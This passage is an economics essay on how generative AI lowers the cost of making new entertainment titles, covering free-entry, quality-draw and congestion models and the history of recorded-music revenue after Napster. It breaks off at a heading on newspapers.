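# Zero marginal cost content: how generative AI changes the economics of entertainment

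## What does it mean for the cost of entertainment to fall to zero?

Books, recorded music, films, television series and video games share an unusual cost structure. Making the work is expensive, but supplying it to one more person costs almost nothing. Economists call such products, which people can store and send as data, information goods. The internet brought the cost of copying and delivering them close to zero a generation ago. Generative AI, the family of models that produce text, images, sound or video from instructions, is now lowering the cost of making the work itself. People describe both changes as "zero marginal cost", which causes confusion because the phrase means little unless they specify the unit.

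### Three marginal costs

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. In entertainment that unit can be one more copy of an existing work, one more title, or one more version of a title made for a single viewer.

The cost of distributing copies fell almost to zero before generative AI, which does not change it. The National Academies' *Information Economics*, a primer written when music still came mostly on CDs, separates this cost from what publishers call first-copy cost, which is everything spent before anyone receives a copy, such as the research, drafts and final manuscript of a book. First-copy cost is the same however many people read the book, whereas distribution cost used to depend heavily on the number of readers because each needed a printed copy. The primer puts the cost of sending a document or a song online at well below one cent, too little to be worth metering.

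Generative AI changes the cost of producing one more title. For a publisher or studio, the marginal cost of a title is its first-copy cost, which until recently meant months or years of somebody's work. According to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), a model costs a great deal to develop and train, but each further output costs very little if the user already has access to the model and a working routine for directing it and reviewing the results. Part of the old first-copy cost has therefore moved to the model's developer, who recovers it through fees. Cheap tools have done some of this before. In a 2001 survey, *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian noted that a $1,000 computer had let anyone lay out a magazine and that an explosion of new magazines had followed. He expected digital video to do the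 same for film.

Generating a personalised version for each viewer brings back a cost per use that the entertainment industry had almost eliminated. Varian's examples of a "market of one", such as a newspaper front page that readers arrange for themselves, mostly recombined existing parts. A generative model can write and render a new scene for each viewer, but each new scene requires another run of the model, and each run has an inference cost, the computing cost of producing one output.

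| One more... | What it costs | Does a bigger audience lower the cost per person? |
|---|---|---|
| copy | storage and transmission, near zero since digitisation | hardly; it is already tiny |
| title | the first-copy cost, which generative AI is lowering | yes, everyone shares it |
| version for one viewer | at least one run of a model, plus any checking | no, each viewer adds the cost again |

### Why the price cannot equal the cost of a copy

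Write F for the first-copy cost, n for the number of people who receive the work and c for the cost of one more copy. The total cost is F + nc, and the average cost per person is

F/n + c

In a textbook market, competition pushes the price down towards marginal cost, c. But a seller who charges c takes in nc and spends F + nc, and so loses F regardless of audience size. To break even, the seller needs an average price of at least F/n + c.

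A rival who only copies the finished work has no F to recover and can sell at c. Copyright exists largely to stop the price from falling that far. Something close to that happened in the nineteenth-century United States, where English authors held no copyright. *Copying and Copyright* (Varian, 2005) describes how American publishers raced one another to reprint English books, so that in 1843 *A Christmas Carol* cost six cents in the United States and the equivalent of $2.50 in England. Part of the gap probably reflects the format, since the American edition seems to have been a pamphlet or newspaper and the English one a bound book.

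Keeping the price above the cost of a copy excludes some people who would have paid enough to cover that cost. If a novel sells for three dollars more than a copy costs, a reader who would have paid only one dollar more than that cost goes without, although serving that reader would have cost almost nothing. *Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1996) points out that free copies would reach everyone who values them above their cost but would raise no money for development. The National Academies' primer finds a fault in each of the usual solutions. Royalties encourage makers to produce what people want but exclude some of those people. Grants allow free distribution but weaken the link to what audiences value. Advertising pays for programmes just good enough to keep people watching. Selling many works together for one price reduces the problem without removing it.

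Zero marginal cost per copy is less unusual than it sounds. In *Digital Economics*, a survey of research on digital markets, Goldfarb and Tucker (2019) point out that simple economic models with a marginal cost of zero look much like models with a positive one, since demand still slopes downward and the seller still picks a price. They consider it more important that information is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others.

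Generative AI lowers F, the fixed cost of making a work. The audience a work needs to break even is F/(p − c), where p is the price, or more generally the revenue per viewer, and c is the cost of delivery per viewer. A drama that earns one dollar per viewer above the cost of delivery needs 300,000 viewers if it costs $300,000 to make, but only 3,000 if it costs $3,000. Works for small audiences become worth making, and so do works by people with no access to capital. This is a large change, but prices can stay well above zero.

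If a million people watch the $3,000 drama, its first-copy cost is 0.3 cents per viewer. If each of them instead gets a drama made from scratch at the same price, the cost is $3,000 per viewer and $3 billion in all. The personal drama costs a million times as much per viewer because a million people share the cost of the other one, and cheaper models do not change that ratio. If generation became ten times cheaper, the shared drama would cost 0.03 cents per viewer and the personal one $300. The absolute gap would shrink, however. If generation became a hundred thousand times cheaper, the personal drama would cost three cents, which many viewers might think worth paying.

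A more realistic product would keep most of the drama the same for everyone and change part of it, such as the names, the setting or one scene. The average cost is then F/n + c + v, where v is the cost of one viewer's changes. If v is 50 cents, serving a million viewers costs about $503,000, compared with $3,000 when they all watch the same version. Varian listed personal versions among the business models that might survive without effective copyright, since a copy tailored to one person's taste is of little use to anyone else. This also makes them expensive, because the cost of tailoring a copy can't be shared among viewers.

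### Nobody knows the size of the audience

The formula treats n as known, but the maker spends F before learning n, and so far no one has found a reliable way to avoid this.

Entertainment is an experience good, which means buyers can judge it only by using it. A shopper can sit in a chair before paying for it, but a reader has to read a fair amount of a novel to know whether it is any good, and by then has less reason to buy it. So people rely instead on trailers, reviews, familiar names and the choices of others.

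In *Uncertainty in the Movie Industry*, De Vany and Walls (1999) studied 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. They found that box-office revenue follows a power law at the top end, meaning that the chance of a film earning more than some large sum x falls roughly in proportion to x^−α, with α below 2. If α were 1.5, a film would be about one thirtieth as likely to pass a revenue mark ten times higher. Under the bell curve that describes people's heights, an outcome ten times the usual would practically never occur. With α below 2 the variance is infinite, so the measured spread doesn't converge however many films one adds to the sample, and a handful of blockbusters determines the average. De Vany and Walls contrast *Waterworld*, which had a star, a budget of $175 million and more than 2,000 screens at its opening, with *Home Alone*, which had no stars, a much smaller budget and half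 as many screens but took nearly four times as much. They concluded that revenue forecasts have "zero precision".

Hollywood can probably predict hits to some extent. McMahon (2013), in *The Rise of a Confident Hollywood*, used the number of theatres at a film's opening as a measure of its distributor's expectations, and found that between 1981 and 2011 Hollywood got better at predicting which films would take more than an average share of revenue. But studios that put a film on thousands of screens are partly buying the result they predict, and ranking a year's wide releases is easier than picking the obscure film that will break out. Most cheap new titles will resemble the obscure film, so their success can still be hard to predict.

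Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested the cause more directly in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The worlds began identically and developed separately. In all eight, downloads were more unequal than among the people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Inequality and unpredictability both rose when the experimenters listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

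Quality still mattered, as measured by a song's popularity among listeners who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could have almost any result. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have far more than 48 songs, as well as advertising and critics. If they are right, a producer who can make a hundred titles for what one used to cost still cannot predict which will succeed, even with a model trained on past hits.

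### Hours do not multiply

Americans averaged 5.16 hours a day of leisure and sports in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That included 2 hours 37 minutes of watching video, 24 minutes of playing games and 16 minutes of reading for personal interest, according to an analysis by VAB, an advertising trade body, that the marketing news site PPC Land covered in September 2026. Sixteen minutes a day is about 97 hours a year, enough for about ten novels at ten hours each, though the average includes many people who read nothing. That time would still be enough for only about ten novels if publishers issued a hundred times as many.

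In music, supply already far exceeds what anyone has time to hear. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a figure of 75,000 AI tracks arriving each day at the streaming service Deezer, while listeners have no more waking hours than they had in 2016. At three minutes a track, one day's arrivals would take a person more than five months to play without sleeping. The economist Herbert Simon wrote long before generative AI that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line quoted in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026).

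The hours in a day limit demand for entertainment less than they seem to. People can move hours from one medium to another, play music while they cook, or pay more for an hour they enjoy more, so spending can rise even if time doesn't. But neither time nor spending could plausibly grow as fast as the number of titles when each costs almost nothing to make.

### What stays costly

Even with generation nearly free, a maker still has to pay for choosing among outputs, direction, computing, marketing, being found, rights and reputation.

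The cost of choosing among a model's outputs is easy to underestimate. If a share q of outputs is good enough to use, and each output costs g to generate and r for a person to review, then one usable output costs (g + r)/q. For example, if one clip in twenty is usable, generating a clip costs 10 cents, and reviewing it takes an editor one minute at 50 cents a minute, a usable clip costs $12. It would still cost $10 if generation were free. Better models help mainly by raising q, and automated review can lower r to the extent that it matches the audience's taste. Someone also has to direct the work, first deciding what it should be and later noticing when forty good clips do not add up to a story. Computing is a small expense for one short text but a large one for long video with many discarded takes, or for anything generated afresh for every viewer.

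Marketing and being found overlap, but a maker can buy marketing and only partly influence whether its work is found. The National Academies' primer treats promotion as an information product in its own right, which sellers make only if they expect it to bring in more than it costs. Being found depends on search and recommendation. Digital technology has greatly reduced search costs, but Goldfarb and Tucker report estimates that an extra click costs consumers more than one might expect, so they stop looking sooner than models with near-zero search costs predict. The design of the recommendation system, which a maker with a thousand new titles does not control, also affects which titles are found. A system that shows "people who bought this also bought" pushes sales towards titles that are already popular, while one that looks for items bought unusually often by the same people brings up rarer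 ones.

Rights cost money to license and then to defend, since somebody has to watch for unauthorised use and act on it. Reputation takes longest to build. It is valuable because entertainment is an experience good. A trusted author, studio or series lets people choose without sampling, which saves them more sampling as the number of unknown titles grows. Analysts of the media business expect profits to move towards assets like these. In *What If All Media is Marketing?*, Shapiro describes a pattern from markets as different as food, stock trading and digital photography. Barriers to entry fall sharply, supply grows rapidly, prices drop towards marginal cost, and value shifts to scarce complements, which become more valuable when a related product gets cheaper. He thinks most content will not be profitable.

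### Abundance or dilution

These facts have led to two opposed predictions. The hopeful one is that audiences gain from abundance. Varian expected in 2005 that falling creation costs would bring more competition and lower prices for legitimate content, and thought this might offset some of the pressure for stronger copyright. Audiences may also get more hits. If nobody can identify hits beforehand, publishers and studios that release only a few titles must be turning some away, and releasing more titles will uncover them. Goldfarb and Tucker cite research on music by Aguiar and Waldfogel that fits this argument. Several songs and musicians that looked marginal in advance sold substantially, so cheaper production led to better music as well as more of it.

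The pessimistic prediction is dilution, in which each work receives less revenue or attention because the number of works grows faster than spending or viewing time. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* derives this in a formal model. As more producers share a fixed amount of attention, the average return falls and a few winners take most of what remains. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) predicts a "barbell" market: AI takes the cheap end, human makers retreat to an expensive niche, and the middle disappears. Nicholas Grous of the investment firm ARK Invest made a similar forecast for video, reported in Fortune (2025). He expected a flood of AI clips and series to make it far harder for new creators to break out, and work from before the flood to command a premium.

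The predictions concern different people, so both could come true. Consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay, can rise while the typical creator's income falls. A lower average also doesn't prove that anyone has lost, because a hundred thousand songs that nobody plays reduce the average number of plays per song without taking listeners from working musicians. The predictions conflict directly on whether audiences will still find good work. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* argues that synthetic works will make it harder for audiences and good creators to find one another, which would hurt audiences too. The hopeful prediction depends on recommendation, criticism and word of mouth continuing to identify good titles as the number of titles grows.

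## What does economic theory predict when making a new work is almost free?

Whether cheaper production helps audiences depends on how many new titles arrive, how good they are, and whether audiences can still find the ones they would like. Economists tend to model these factors separately. Free-entry models predict the number of titles, random-draw models describe their quality, and congestion models describe how hard they are to find. Each type of model omits most of what the others cover, so the same fall in cost can help audiences in one and hurt them in another.

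### Free entry into a limited pool

Suppose that buyers spend a fixed total R each year on some kind of entertainment, that every title has the same expected revenue, and that anyone can make a title for a first-copy cost F. If N titles share the pool, each expects to earn R/N. Another title is worth making as long as R/N exceeds F, so entry stops when the two are equal:

N = R/F

If R is $100 million and a title costs $10,000 to make, 10,000 titles enter and earn $10,000 each on average. If the cost falls to $100, a million titles enter and earn $100 each on average, though most earn less because a few hits take so much of the money. Makers spend $100 million in total on production in both cases, because they put everything they save per title into making more titles.

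A maker who still spends $10,000 on a title now has to earn a hundred times as much as the average title. A famous novelist may manage that easily, but a competent but unknown one probably won't.

Average revenue per title falls with the cost of making one, even if total spending grows. Suppose each doubling of the number of titles raises spending by about 7%. When the cost falls to $100, total spending grows to $167 million, but 1.67 million titles enter, so the average is still $100. Under free entry, extra spending attracts new titles until average revenue equals the cost of making a title.

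The weakest assumption is that people make things only for money. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), a study of AI in the book market, includes other gratifications among an author's reasons to write. If a title costs $100 to make and making it is worth $50 to its maker apart from the revenue, people keep adding titles until the average one earns $50, which takes two million titles. If the pleasure is worth more than the cost, revenue doesn't limit the number of titles. Over-optimism also raises the number. Platforms can hold it down (Amazon limits how many books an author may upload in a day), and so can concentrated ownership. A company that owned half the catalogue would make fewer new titles, because half of the sales each one took from other titles would be its own.

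### When entry is excessive

A million titles may or may not be too many. In *Free entry and social inefficiency* (1986), Mankiw and Whinston compare the number of firms that enter a market with the number that a planner would choose, if the planner could control entry but not how firms behave afterwards. Each firm pays a set-up cost and then competes. The effect of one more firm on total welfare is roughly

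the entrant's profit − (price − marginal cost) × the output that other firms lose

An entrant considers only its own profit, so it may enter even when its entry lowers total welfare. Mankiw and Whinston use the term "business stealing" for the output that existing firms lose to an entrant. It matters a great deal in entertainment because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make, so a firm that loses a sale loses nearly the full price. In their example with identical products and a straight-line demand curve, seven firms enter where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. The welfare losses are proportionally smaller than the excess entry, at 7.8% and 3.8% respectively of the most surplus the market could yield before set-up costs.

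Novels and songs, however, are not identical products. A new title is worth more to its fans than its maker can collect from them, which tends to make entry too low. Mankiw and Whinston show that this variety effect can outweigh business stealing, and under one standard model of consumers' taste for variety it always does.

They also show that as set-up costs approach zero, the number of surplus firms can grow without limit while the welfare loss shrinks to nothing, provided that competition pushes prices towards marginal cost as firms multiply. In another of their examples, the firms act as a cartel and keep the price at the monopoly level. Firms then keep entering until set-up costs use up all the profit, however small each firm's cost is, and the welfare loss approaches half of the potential surplus. A subscription service resembles the cartel in that another thousand songs do not lower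 the monthly fee, so excess entry may not become harmless as songs become cheap to make.

*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (1999) measured the problem in 135 US metropolitan markets, inferring what stations cost to run from the point at which entry stopped. Leaving out the benefit to listeners, it found that free entry caused a loss equal to 40% of the industry's revenue, compared with the best number of stations. Entry would have been optimal if extra programming was worth over three times as much to listeners as extra listeners were to advertisers, who paid 4.5 cents per listener per hour. That is about 14 cents for an hour of radio, which is plausible. Whether there were too many stations therefore depends on what extra programming is worth to listeners, an amount that nobody pays and that is hard to measure. The same will be true of most free or flat-fee entertainment.

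### Random draws of quality

The free-entry model treats titles as interchangeable. In the random-draw model that Reimers and Waldfogel use, each title's quality is random, and its maker learns it only after release. Quality means whatever makes people buy a book, so a badly written thriller that sells well counts as high quality.

Suppose people write 1,000 titles whose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and AI then adds 2,000 titles with the same spread but a mean of −1. Average quality falls to −0.67, but the number of titles above quality 1 rises by 29%, from about 159 to 204. The increase is smaller at higher thresholds, at 12% above quality 2 and about 5% above quality 3. Someone who picks titles at random would notice a decline, while someone who reads only the best would have slightly more to choose from.

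The spread of the AI titles matters at least as much as their average. In the table, their mean stays at −1 and only the standard deviation changes.

| Titles on offer | Above quality 1 | Above quality 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human titles only | 159 | 23 |
| plus 2,000 AI titles, standard deviation 0.5 | 159 | 23 |
| plus 2,000 AI titles, standard deviation 1 | 204 | 25 |
| plus 2,000 AI titles, standard deviation 1.5 | 341 | 68 |

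If AI titles are all mediocre, a demanding reader gains nothing from them, however many there are, but titles with the same average quality and much more variation triple the number of very good ones. Average quality alone is therefore not enough to predict how much readers benefit, and a model that improves by becoming more reliable could help them less than one that occasionally produces something excellent.

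In this example, AI adds titles without changing the human ones, so the number of high-quality titles cannot fall. If AI changes how everyone writes, the best titles can get worse. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate such a shift by comparing 200,000 titles with mean quality 0 to a million with mean quality −0.5. They present the 200th-best title as better in the larger group, but an exact calculation puts it slightly lower, at 3.04 against 3.09, because having five times as many titles does not quite make up for the lower mean at that rank.

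Competition could also make human work worse. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) had 219 professional and student artists each make two illustrations from excerpts of novels, and they link a drop in quality with generative AI to a lower return on effort. A small decline would be enough to cancel the gains. If the mean quality of the human titles fell by 0.2 in the example with equal spreads, there would be 161 titles above quality 1, about as many as before AI, and only 17 above quality 2. Human makers leaving the market would have a similar effect. If one human title in eight disappeared at random, the number above quality 2 would be no higher than before AI. But departures may not be random. The free-entry model suggests that makers with low sales will leave first, which would protect the best titles.

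### What the surplus formula counts

To turn a list of qualities into a benefit for buyers, economists often use a formula from the logit model of choice. If the titles have qualities δ₁, δ₂ and so on, consumer surplus per person is proportional to

log(1 + exp(δ₁) + exp(δ₂) + ...)

The model assumes that each person values a title at its quality δ plus a personal taste, drawn at random and separately for each title. The person picks the title they value most or buys nothing, an option represented by the 1. The logarithm gives the average value of the best option.

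In the example with equal spreads, the human titles contribute about 1,649 to the sum and the AI titles 1,213. AI titles account for 42% of purchases, but surplus rises only from 7.41 to 7.96, or 7%, because most of their buyers would otherwise have found something nearly as good. The percentage gain in surplus depends heavily on the appeal of buying nothing. If half the population had bought nothing before AI arrived, the same proportional addition to the sum would raise surplus by 45%.

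The formula can give absurd results for large numbers of bad titles. A million titles of quality −5 contribute 6,738 to the sum, so the formula values them above the 1,000 human titles, even though fewer than one person in a hundred would choose a given one over nothing. This happens because the formula adds a separate random taste for each title, and among a million titles everybody has a few they happen to like very much. If someone uploaded the same novel under two covers, the formula would count the second as new variety. It also assumes that people find the titles that suit them without effort.

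Reimers and Waldfogel use a more careful version, the nested logit, in which a parameter σ between 0 and 1 measures how closely books substitute for one another. If n titles have equal quality, they count as only n^(1−σ) titles. A million count as about 2,200 at their main value of σ, 0.443, and as 32 when σ is 0.75. At the main value, AI books added 7.2% to consumer surplus in 2025, compared with 9.8% if σ is 0.25 and 3.2% if it is 0.75. The nested logit improves on the plain formula, but it still applies a single σ to all books, so twenty AI guides to Lisbon count as no more alike than twenty novels.

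The estimate also depends on which books are compared. The paper's January 2026 version compared whole periods, drawing titles from the books of 2023 to 2025 instead of those from 2020 to 2022. Surplus fell by 13% if the number of releases stayed the same and rose by 53% if it tripled. The May revision instead removed books with detected AI text from a single year's releases, which gave the 7.2% estimate. The latest abstract, under the new title *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), gives no percentage and calls the gain modest.

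The calculation removes the AI books but leaves the quality of every human book as inferred from its actual use. If AI books had made human ones harder to find, people would already be using the human ones less, and the calculation would not restore that lost use or count it as a harm. Reimers and Waldfogel find that use of human-written books stayed roughly stable, so this omission may not have mattered much for books so far.

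### When volume makes good work harder to find

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* puts the harm directly into the buyer's utility:

U = θq − p − β log(1 + ηD)

Here q is the quality of the work, θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, p is the price and D is the volume of AI content. The last term is "information pollution", where β is how much buyers suffer from clutter and η is the scale of the volume. Production is "non-convex" because the cheapest method switches abruptly. The cost of human work rises with the square of its quality, while AI can cheaply make anything up to a quality ceiling but nothing above it. As AI gets cheaper, prices fall and D grows. If β is above some threshold, the pollution outweighs the lower prices and total welfare falls.

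The proof relies on the fact that a large enough penalty will exceed any given benefit, so the result depends on β. In the model, β is set at 2.0, a value "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare", meaning welfare that rises with AI volume and later falls. The value isn't based on measured search costs in an actual market. Even with this value, total welfare rises by 261% in the main comparison, because many people who could not afford human work start buying cheap AI work. The decline appears only in runs with a higher β.

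The penalty also takes a strange form. It is the same for everyone who buys anything, so a reader who pre-orders each novel by a favourite author suffers as much as one who browses. It therefore doesn't affect the choice between human and AI work. In this model, clutter makes some people stop buying altogether, but nobody ends up with a worse title because a better one was hard to find. A flood of bad human titles would do no harm. The harm from one more unit of AI content, βη/(1+ηD), shrinks as the volume grows, whereas on a road each extra car usually does more harm as traffic builds. The proposed tax equals that expression, so for a given β and η it would be highest when there was least AI content.

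The result shows that congestion could reverse the gains, but it gives little reason to expect that it will. In the model, a reliable label for human work would reduce or remove the penalty for people who shop only among labelled works.

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), congestion arises from search. The model describes a marketplace for stock images, where every image costs buyers the same. Makers choose whether to enter and whether to use AI. A buyer decides whether to visit, looks at one image picked at random, and buys it if it is good enough. Buyers are more likely to visit when the average chance of finding a good enough image is higher and when the catalogue is larger. Unappealing AI images therefore discourage visits by lowering that chance, but encourage them by enlarging the catalogue.

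A small example shows how these effects balance. Suppose 20% of potential makers offer human titles that satisfy a visitor 25% of the time, and AI brings in another 30% of makers whose titles satisfy a visitor 15% of the time. The average chance of success drops from 25% to 19%. Let the share of people who visit equal that chance plus t times the share of makers present, where t measures the taste for a large catalogue. If t is 1, visits rise from 45% to 69% and total sales grow by 17%. If t is 0.2, visits stay at 29% and total sales shrink by 24%. Even in the growing market, a human title sells 39% less often than before. Here too the outcome depends on an assumed number, but different values of t lead to different patterns of sales, so the assumption can be checked.

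Assuming that visitors look at only one random title surely exaggerates congestion. If visitors in the example could look at ten titles, their chance of finding something would fall only from 94% to 88%. Ranking and filters help further, and Goldberg and Lam note that a platform's matching technology shifts the threshold between growth and contraction. But if human titles were one in a hundred and the rest were worthless, a visitor who looked at ten random titles would find something less than 3% of the time. Actual platforms fall between the logit formula, in which buyers see every title, and this search model, in which they see only one. The better a platform's recommendations work, the closer it is to the logit formula.

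### Telling the models apart

Falling average revenue doesn't show which model is right, because free entry lowers it by definition, and weak random draws and congestion lower it too. Goldberg and Lam instead rely on a combination of total sales, the quality of what sells and the share of titles with any sales. The table gives the patterns associated with AI entry in their model.

| Total sales | Quality of titles sold | Share of titles that sell | What it points to |
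|---|---|---|---|
| fall | falls | falls | congestion outweighs variety |
| rise | falls | falls | wider choice makes up for lower average quality |
| rise | rises | falls | buyers gain while makers compete harder |
| rise | rises | rises | AI titles are so much better that human makers may vanish |

They place their own marketplace in the third row. Totals like these don't explain why a given human title sells less. Its buyers may have moved to an AI title they prefer, or they may have failed to find it and bought nothing. Search records would help distinguish the two, especially the share of searches that end without a purchase. Comparing new makers with established ones would also help, because congestion should hurt new makers more. They depend on being found, while readers search for established makers by name.

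For the random-draw model, the useful comparison is the quality of the 100th-best or 1,000th-best release before and after AI, measured the same way. The model also assumes that human work stays the same, which has to be checked separately with data on what people make. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) provides such data from the illustration site Pixiv, where artists cut their uploads more if they drew characters from franchises with heavier AI competition. For books, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a study of 14,419 self-published titles that examines whether books with AI text expand the market or take sales and rank from other books.

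A platform could run a cleaner test by hiding AI titles from a random group of users for a few months. If that group bought less and left the platform more often, the AI titles were adding variety that people wanted. If it bought the same amount but from human makers, the AI titles were mostly taking sales from them. If it bought more, the AI titles were making it harder to find titles people wanted. The experiment would measure this congestion, which economists have so far had to assume. It would miss the slower effects on who makes new work, since makers would still face the whole market.

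## What happened when copying and distribution became free?

Without such experiments, forecasters mostly argue from history, most often from the years after 1999, when the internet made copying and distribution almost free. In *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, Casado and Wang (2023), two investors at Andreessen Horowitz, write that the microchip brought the marginal cost of computing to zero, the internet did the same for distribution, and generative AI promises to do so for creation. They argue that demand grew each time by more than enough to make up for the lower price, and they expect AI to bring more jobs and a larger economy too.

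Free distribution came early to recorded music, newspapers and encyclopaedias, and sellers in all three industries lost most of their old revenue. Only recorded music has recovered much of it across the industry as a whole.

### Recorded music after Napster

Napster, a program for swapping music files between users' computers, appeared in 1999. It had reached 80 million users when it closed in 2001, according to *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?* (Vázquez, 2025). Record companies then sued thousands of individuals. A court ordered one of them, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, to pay $222,000 over 24 songs. File-sharing continued on other services.

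The table shows worldwide revenue in billions of dollars. The figures come from *Global Music Report 2025* (2025) by IFPI, the recording industry's trade body, except for the last row, which comes from its *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). The last column adjusts the totals for inflation using US consumer prices, which is only a rough guide for a worldwide sum.

| Year | CDs, vinyl and other physical formats | Downloads | Streaming | Total | Total in 2025 dollars |
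|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 21.9 | none | none | 21.9 | 42 |
| 2004 | 17.7 | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 18.9 | 32 |
| 2009 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 14.3 | 21 |
| 2014 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 12.9 | 18 |
| 2019 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 18.5 | 23 |
| 2024 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 20.4 | 29.6 | 30 |
| 2025 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 31.7 | 32 |

Recorded music revenue fell by 41% between 1999 and 2014, or by nearly 60% after inflation. Before inflation, it passed its 1999 level in 2021 and is now 45% above it, but in real terms it is still about a quarter below. These comparisons overstate the recovery, because the 1999 total counts only physical sales, while the later totals include fees from broadcasters, public venues and film-makers. Without those fees, the 2025 total is about $28 billion, a third below 1999 in real terms. Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026*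 notes that these are wholesale figures, meaning they count the money that reaches labels, distributors and artists. It puts the 2014 low at $13.1 billion, which reflects IFPI's revisions to past years as exchange rates change.

Legal downloads peaked at about $4.2 billion in 2012, too little to offset the drop of more than $15 billion in annual physical sales by then. Most of the industry's recovery came from subscriptions. In 2025, 837 million people used a paid streaming account, and subscriptions brought in 52.4% of revenue, or roughly $20 per user for the year at wholesale.

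Casado and Wang's prediction fits recorded music poorly if it is about spending. The price of hearing one more song fell to zero, and 25 years later people still spend less on recordings, in real terms, than they did before. The prediction fits better if it is about listening. The consultancy Bain's *In an AI Age, People Still Want the Radio Star* reports that on-demand streams more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2023 while revenue per stream fell by about 30%. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they play, so they were not responding to a lower price per song, and these figures are not evidence of strongly elastic demand. Much of the growth came from new subscribers, many of them in poorer countries where the fee is lower.

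People who compare AI with Napster are usually thinking of what came after Napster. In *I'm the Napster CEO and I agree with Pinterest* (2026), Acunto, who runs the company that now uses the Napster name, backs a call by Pinterest's chief executive to end the "Napster phase of AI", in which access comes before payment. *What's Past is Prologue* (2025), the record of a panel on copyright history, mentions a reporter who called the settlement between authors and the AI company Anthropic "generative AI's Napster moment". Vázquez hopes licensing will follow the lawsuits, as iTunes and Spotify followed Napster. Bain advises labels to repeat what they did with Spotify.

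If that is the forecast, recovery could be slow to start, since fifteen years passed between Napster's launch and the low point. The labels also had an advantage that they may lack with AI. Listeners wanted particular songs that the labels owned, so a legal service had to pay to offer a full catalogue. A music generator may need recordings to train on, but a listener who wants calm music for working does not need any particular label's song.

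### How much of the fall did piracy cause?

If free copies caused the fall in music revenue, the lesson is that sellers can lose payment for existing works. If revenue fell because people no longer had to buy an album of twelve songs to get the two they wanted, the lesson is more about how sellers package their work.

Most economists who have studied the decline in music sales blame piracy for a large part of it. CultureCase (2016), a digest of arts research, covers a review in which the economist Stan Liebowitz compared estimates of file-sharing's share of the decline. Most estimates imply that file-sharing could account for the whole decline up to about 2005. Some exceed 100%, which means that sales would have grown without it. By 2013, revenue had fallen 70% in the United States and 62% elsewhere after inflation, but few of the studies used data from after 2005, when downloads of single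 songs and the 2008 recession make the effect of piracy harder to isolate.

According to Copyright and Technology's *Yes, Piracy Does Cause Economic Harm* (2013), Smith and Telang's literature review found 25 studies that detected harm from piracy and four that did not. The film studios' trade association helped pay for the review. The count also doesn't reflect how large the effect was in each study.

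The best-known dissent comes from Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016), who defend their 2007 study in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*. Comparing downloads with sales directly is misleading, because a popular album has many of both. They instead used German school holidays, which affected American downloads without changing Americans' demand for the music. German students supplied many of the files that Americans downloaded, so during the holidays more files were available and American downloads went faster. If downloads replaced purchases, American sales should have dipped in those weeks, but sales barely changed. They concluded that piracy reduced sales by at most 3%, less than a third of the drop in 2002.

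Liebowitz objected that too few German students shared files to affect supply in the United States. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied with a survey in which 11% of German children aged 6 to 13 said they downloaded music every week. Their download data came from two servers over 17 weeks in late 2002, when a download was slow and often failed. Even if their result holds for that autumn, it is weak evidence about 2008, when a pirated file was a much better substitute for a CD. In *File-Sharing and Copyright* (2009), an earlier survey of the evidence, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf wrote that many studies attributed up to a fifth of the decline to piracy, far less than Liebowitz found in much the same literature. The balance of evidence favours a large effect from piracy in the early years, with the switch from albums to single songs adding to the decline later.

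### Did less money mean less music?

The labels argued that piracy would eventually hurt listeners too, because falling revenue would pay for less new music. *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (Waldfogel, 2012) tested this by estimating how good each year's releases were.

In NBER's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* (2012), Waldfogel built three indexes of music quality. The first combines 88 retrospective rankings by critics, such as lists of the best albums of a decade, and covers more than 16,000 works released from 1960 to 2007. The second uses radio airplay from 2004 to 2008. Stations play older songs less, so he estimated the usual decline with age and identified the years whose songs got more airplay than their age would predict. The third does the same with sales, using the industry's gold and platinum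 awards. The critics' index had been falling in the late 1990s and levelled off after 2000. The other two rose substantially after 1999. The flow of new releases seems to have been at least as strong as before, and independent labels produced a growing share of the successful albums.

The airplay and sales indexes depend on the correction for age. If songs began to go out of fashion faster or slower than before, that would show up in the indexes as a change in quality. The critics' lists don't need the correction, and they show no fall in quality either, which is reassuring. But nobody can observe the music that people would have made without Napster, and it might have been even better.

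The finding is surprising because the free-entry formula, N = R/F, predicts half as many titles if revenue halves and costs stay the same, and apparently nothing like that happened. Some musicians would record for almost nothing, but the more likely explanation is that home recording and online distribution were making releases much cheaper at the same time. We therefore can't infer from Waldfogel's result what free copying does when production stays expensive. The result does show that an industry can lose much of its revenue without listeners getting worse music, which is encouraging for anyone who expects audiences to benefit from AI.

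### Newspapers

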